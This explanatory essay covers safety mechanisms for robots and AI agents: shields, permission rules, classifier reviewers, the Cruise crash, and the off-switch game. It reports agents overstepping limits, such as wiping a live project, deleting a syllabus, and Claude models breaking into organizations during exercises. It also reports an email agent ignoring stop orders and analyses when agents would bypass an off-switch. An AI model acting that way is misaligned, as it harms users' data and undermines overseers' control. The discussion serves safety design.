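*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield for robots that uses a statistical model to give a range for each prediction. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if a fallback controller took over right after it. If the whole predicted range stays safe and ends in a region already proven safe, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over. The chances of error at each step add up, so a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees at least a 90% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps.

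The proof requires a fallback controller and a safe region from the start, a model whose predicted ranges are accurate, and errors that roughly follow a bell curve. Some violations occurred early in training, because the model had not yet seen enough data for its ranges to be accurate, but by the end there were none in any of the ten test environments. The hardest test was a hopping robot with 11 observed variables. It stayed upright every time, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the region researchers could prove safe was too small.

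### Permission rules and reviewers for software agents

Nobody has a complete model of a user's computer, but designers can still limit an agent with permission rules, because the operating system already checks every attempt to open, change or delete a file. The rules might let a coding agent read the whole project, write only to the test copy, and delete nothing without asking. Each check searches the list of rules for the requested operation and file, then allows the operation, refuses it or asks the user.

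Such a rule doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgment. If Summer Yue's agent had been able to read her mailbox but not delete from it, it would have done no damage when it lost her instruction to wait.

Where the check takes place affects what it can catch. A rule that checked only the folder name in the coding agent's command would have approved the deletion that destroyed the live project, because the command named the right folder. If the agent's account had lacked permission to change the live project, the deletion would have failed when it reached those files, whether or not it got there through a junction.

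Permission rules are also crude. They can separate one folder from another, but not an outdated draft from the only copy of a thesis in the same folder. They work only if the surrounding software applies them, and Zhong and colleagues found failures in that software in most of the reports they collected.

For decisions that depend on meaning, developers can use a classifier, often a second language model, to review each action. The classifier reads the user's instructions and the proposed command, then approves or blocks the command. It can mistakenly let a harmful action through (a *miss*) or block a harmless one (a *false alarm*).

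The disk example shows how much each matters. Suppose the agent always proposes to delete at once, and makes a backup instead if the reviewer objects. As before, one disk in five holds an irreplaceable file, and a backup fails to save it 5% of the time. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of the dangerous deletions and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the harmless ones, the expected value is

8.7 − 8.7*m* − 3.2*f*

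Raising the miss rate by one percentage point therefore does as much harm as raising the false alarm rate by 2.7 points. To keep the chance of a loss below 5% per task, the reviewer can miss at most 21% of dangerous deletions. False alarms would do much more harm if they stopped the work instead of triggering a backup.

A reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show how many unauthorized actions it catches. AuthorizationBench's scoring model had 97% agreement with a human checker, but agents overstepped in only about a fifth of the runs, so a reviewer that approved everything would have been right about 80% of the time. The scoring model also had a list of unauthorized actions for each task and judged finished runs, whereas a live reviewer has to decide what the user would object to before seeing the result.

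A reviewer's misses may not be independent. A reviewer that doesn't recognize directory junctions will approve the same dangerous command every time. Running the reviewer twice wouldn't help, but a file permission might, because file permissions fail for different reasons.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind to much more powerful systems. In 2024 a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a framework called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behavior meets the specification in that model. The verifier might prove that harm is impossible or set an upper limit on its probability.

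The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers every case in the model, while testing covers only the situations someone has tried. A proof can also cover agents that nobody understands. For example, the safety theorems for the shields of Yun, Goodall and Belardinelli hold for any task policy, including a badly trained one. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so people could let an untrusted AI write the proof and use a small, trusted program to check it.

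Critics object that the proof covers only the given model and rule. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, had already limited what they tried to prove for this reason. Their method checks every possible execution of a belief-desire-intention program against a requirement. It can show that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They don't try to prove what will actually happen, because they think no model of the real world can be exact.

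The coding agent might well have passed their test, because it apparently believed it was deleting an old copy. A proof about the script's effects would have been no better if the model of the disk had left out junctions. Similarly, Claude models broke into real organizations during security exercises in which their instructions said they had no internet connection. A valid proof that they could not harm outside systems would probably have relied on that false assumption.

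The specification has the same weakness. Proving that a robot stays half a meter from a wall is feasible because distance is easy to define, but "don't destroy anything the user cares about" has no such definition. A proof that the agent obeys some substitute for that rule may be of little use. AI systems that are better at mathematics could make proofs much easier to produce, but that wouldn't show whether the substitute was a good one.

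Defenders can reply that the model only has to include everything that could really happen, even if it also includes a lot that couldn't. Robust shields do this by using ranges of probabilities, and a designer could allow for any folder leading somewhere else. This is a good answer for known uncertainties. But each allowance makes the filter more restrictive, as the classical shield for the drone shows, and the designer still has to think of each possibility, such as the redirected folder, before allowing for it.

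The objection is therefore much stronger against a guarantee for an agent with unrestricted internet access than against one for a drone that must stay below a ceiling or a program confined to one directory. In those narrow cases, a proof also helps after an accident. If the filter provably enforces its rule in the model, investigators can focus on whether the rule was wrong, the model left something out, or the real machine didn't run the filter as written.

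## Stopping, falling back and undoing

When a filter approves a bad action, it has usually relied on a model that left something out. The system then needs to detect that events are not going as planned and have something safe to do next. Either step can fail, and a 2023 robotaxi collision in San Francisco is an unusually well-documented example of both failures.

### Checking the plan against the world

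In robotics, *execution monitoring* means comparing the effects a plan should have had with those the sensors report. Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, did this by 1972. For each remaining part of a plan, its software stored the conditions that part needed to work. Before every action, it looked for the latest part whose conditions held and carried on from there. Shakey therefore repeated steps that had failed, skipped steps that had become unnecessary, and made a new plan if no part of the old one fitted the situation.

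For the softbot, this would mean checking that the copy on the tape is readable before deleting the original file. If it is, the softbot continues. If not, it copies the file again, and if the tape drive is broken, it looks for another way to free space or stops. The absence of an error message is not a sufficient check, because it shows only that the copying command finished.

In *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues describe a robot that also revises its model when it finds a mismatch. The robot uses the model to predict future situations and gives each one a risk value, the severity of a possible accident times its probability. These values come from general principles, such as keeping plastic away from heat. The robot can then work out a safety margin. If no sequence of *n* permitted actions leads to an unacceptable situation,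 it can take any *n* of them safely, which leaves *n* steps in which to notice an error. The margin's reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

By the developer's figures, the coding agent that wiped a live project ran a script that deleted about 470 live files a second. A monitor that checked the project once a second and could halt the script immediately would have limited the loss to several hundred files instead of 48,218. Monitoring an irreversible action can therefore reduce the damage, but it can't prevent what happens before the monitor reacts.

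*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, recommends monitoring during use because designers' assumptions never fully match reality. One of its examples is checking that a robot stays below a safe speed. Such a monitor detects only the deviations it was designed to measure.

### No fallback is safe everywhere

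Stopping is often a good fallback action for a robot arm, but it can cause harm in other systems. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a program that stops halfway through updating a set of accounts may leave some of them wrong. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven cars that brake when their data connection drops. In its simulation, there was a non-negligible chance that the car behind would hit the braking car. The collision would be worse if a large truck were behind instead.

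Developers of self-driving cars call the state they aim for after a failure a *minimal risk condition*. The name overstates the requirement. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the industry document that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so some other action might carry less risk.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a graded set of fallbacks. Cruise (2024) published them in a regulatory filing that contains two reports it had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

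| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Performance has suffered | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system has failed | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
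| 5 | The whole main driving system has failed | Stops quickly in its lane |

This scheme is sensible for faults, but it ranks situations by how well the car can still drive, and driving can be the most dangerous option even when the car works perfectly.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the street ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. The filing gives these times, in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

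| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
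| 5.8 | The car registers a fault in its wheel movements and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. After an impact, the software chose its response partly by where on the car the impact had happened, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. The sensors used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software concluded that something had hit the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. It would probably have stayed where it was if either error had been avoided.

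The software's failure to recognize the woman as a person made no difference to this choice, because it treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The monitoring partly worked, since it stopped the car early when the wheels weren't turning as expected. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A speed monitor would not have detected a problem, because the car never exceeded 7.7 mph while pulling over.

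It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. But it also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning. The car had been tracking her as she stood a few feet away in the path of the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with a collision, but it sped up from about 15 mph when she paused there to 19 mph just before it braked.

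Commentators disagree much less about what came next. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to design a car that moved out of the way so quickly.

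Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), says that moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still in the October collision. But staying still would be wrong for a car hit on a railway crossing, so the choice of fallback still depends on recognizing the situation.

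### When nothing has broken

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. The parts apparently worked as built, whereas traditional safety engineering deals mainly with parts that break.

The car industry has a standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by *functional insufficiencies*. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes two kinds. In an *insufficiency of specification*, the stated requirements are incomplete or otherwise contribute to hazardous behavior. In a *performance insufficiency*, the technology isn't good enough, for instance because a radar's range is too short. Either kind becomes dangerous only in particular scenarios, some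 of which are unknown when the analysis begins.

The standard therefore treats a gap in the specification, like a weak sensor, as a cause of hazards in its own right. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* applies this to fallbacks. If a specified fallback can't handle a foreseeable situation, such as a car close behind, the specification is insufficient even if the brakes work perfectly.

The Cruise collision seems to involve both kinds of insufficiency. Losing track of the woman was a performance insufficiency. A rule that let the car move after hitting a possible pedestrian, without first locating that person, looks like an insufficiency of specification. Better sensors would make the rule cause harm less often but would not correct it.

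Finding such gaps is still difficult. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) observes that ISO 21448 requires developers to identify insufficient specifications but doesn't explain how to specify a vehicle's intended behavior.

Recalls by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, show how the gaps are found in practice. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after some drove into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. The software could not recognize the zones or closed ramps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

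In November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier. The state said that three had driven into construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Reports differ on how many vehicles the recall covers.

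The short public descriptions don't make clear which kind of insufficiency caused the problem. Failing to see cones would be a performance insufficiency, and lacking an adequate rule for a police car that blocks the road would be a specification insufficiency. Closed freeway lanes caused a second recall within about five months, so whatever Waymo changed in June did not cover every case. Because no final fix is ready, the cars are staying off freeways. This fallback for a whole fleet is easier to get right than one for a moving car because nobody has to choose it in a fraction of a second.

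### Letting a person switch the agent off

Many fallbacks end with a person who can stop the system, which assumes that the agent won't prevent this. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so an agent that pursues only its objective has a reason to keep running.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an agent would prefer to leave its off-switch working. The agent aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

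Suppose the disk agent is considering deleting immediately. As before, one disk in five holds an irreplaceable file, deleting is worth 10, and losing the file subtracts 50. The person can tell whether the deletion is safe but makes the wrong decision with probability *q*.

| | No irreplaceable file (80%) | Irreplaceable file (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 10 | −40 | 0 |
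| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10(1 − *q*) | −40*q* | 8 − 16*q* |

Waiting is worth 8 if the person never errs, and it beats both alternatives as long as the person's error rate *q* is below one half. At one half, the person's answer is no better than a coin flip, so the agent gains nothing by listening. If the agent could also make a backup without asking, which is worth 5.5, it would wait only if the person erred less than about 16% of the time.

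Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for the decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. An agent that is certain about the action's value gains nothing by waiting and has a reason to bypass any person who might decide wrongly.

They also derived a formula for a fallible person. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

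σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here *s* is how strongly, on average, the person's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has more reason to wait when it is uncertain, and more reason to go ahead when it is confident in its guess and the person is unreliable.

An agent is sometimes right to continue when a user tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not offer the toddler an off-switch. But the agent has to judge whether a user is competent to stop it, and if it underestimates its users, it will override people who were right.

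Their model of human error is also rather optimistic, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. With one plausible setting (β = 10 in their formula), the disk's owner would allow 73% of harmless deletions but only 2% of destructive ones, and waiting would be worth about 5.7. But the experienced users Mittal and colleagues surveyed thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. If a person allows every harmless deletion and misses half the dangerous ones, waiting is still worth 4, but the agent destroys a file on one disk in ten.

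A wrong starting belief can do more damage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the agent decides based on its own belief about the action's value. Suppose the true chance of an irreplaceable file is still 20% and the person errs 10% of the time, so waiting is really worth 6.4.

- If the agent believes the chance is 1%, it expects 9.5 from deleting and about 8.9 from waiting. It deletes without asking, which is really worth 0.
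- If it believes the chance is 90%, it expects to lose 2.7 by waiting, so it switches itself off and frees no space.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people with limited rationality. The agent must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

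Another gap in the original game, which its inventors acknowledge, is that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. An agent with another source might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to act.

The game also concerns what an agent has reason to do, which isn't always what real agents do. Summer Yue's email agent kept going despite her orders to stop, but killing its processes stopped it. For today's software agents, a control that works from outside the model is safer than a message the model has to read and obey.

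### Making errors reversible

Even a perfect off-switch can't restore what the agent has already destroyed. If the user can undo an action, the monitor can be slower and people can make more mistakes without much harm.

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described how Claude, asked to renumber pages, had deleted a year of lecture notes and the whole current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service. The developer who lost the live project had no up-to-date copy to restore.

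The difference came from how Dropbox stores files, not from how careful the agents were. Dropbox keeps deleted files on its own servers for a time, and a command on the user's computer doesn't immediately erase those copies. A backup protects against an agent's error only if the same error can't also destroy the backup, which is a good reason to deny the agent permission to delete backups. The user also has to notice the loss before the storage period ends.

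There is little evidence on how much such measures help. Zhong and colleagues report a figure of 40% for losses that were at least partly permanent, but it isn't broken down by whether users had backups, so we can't tell from it how many losses backups would have prevented.

Staging a change means making it in steps that the agent can check and reverse. For example, an agent could move files to a holding folder and delete them a month later if nobody has missed them. But files in a holding folder on the same disk take up as much space as before, so the softbot would not have met its target until the month was over. To meet it sooner, the softbot would have needed to move the files to another disk or to tape.

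A rehearsal also has to include the dangerous step. Renaming the coding agent's old copy before deleting it would have been easy to undo, but it would not have exposed the danger, because the live files disappeared only when the script followed the junctions. A dry run, which lists the files a script would delete without deleting them, could have worked, because the list would have contained 55,550 files when the old copy held only 7,332.

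Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or driving over a person. The agent can ask for confirmation before taking them. If it asks only before irreversible steps, the user has fewer questions to answer and more reason to read them. But the agent has to know that a step is irreversible and describe it correctly. The coding agent believed it was removing a disposable copy, and if it had asked to delete the old copy, the developer would probably have agreed. The developer would surely have refused if the question had included the list from the dry run, with 48,218 live files on it.
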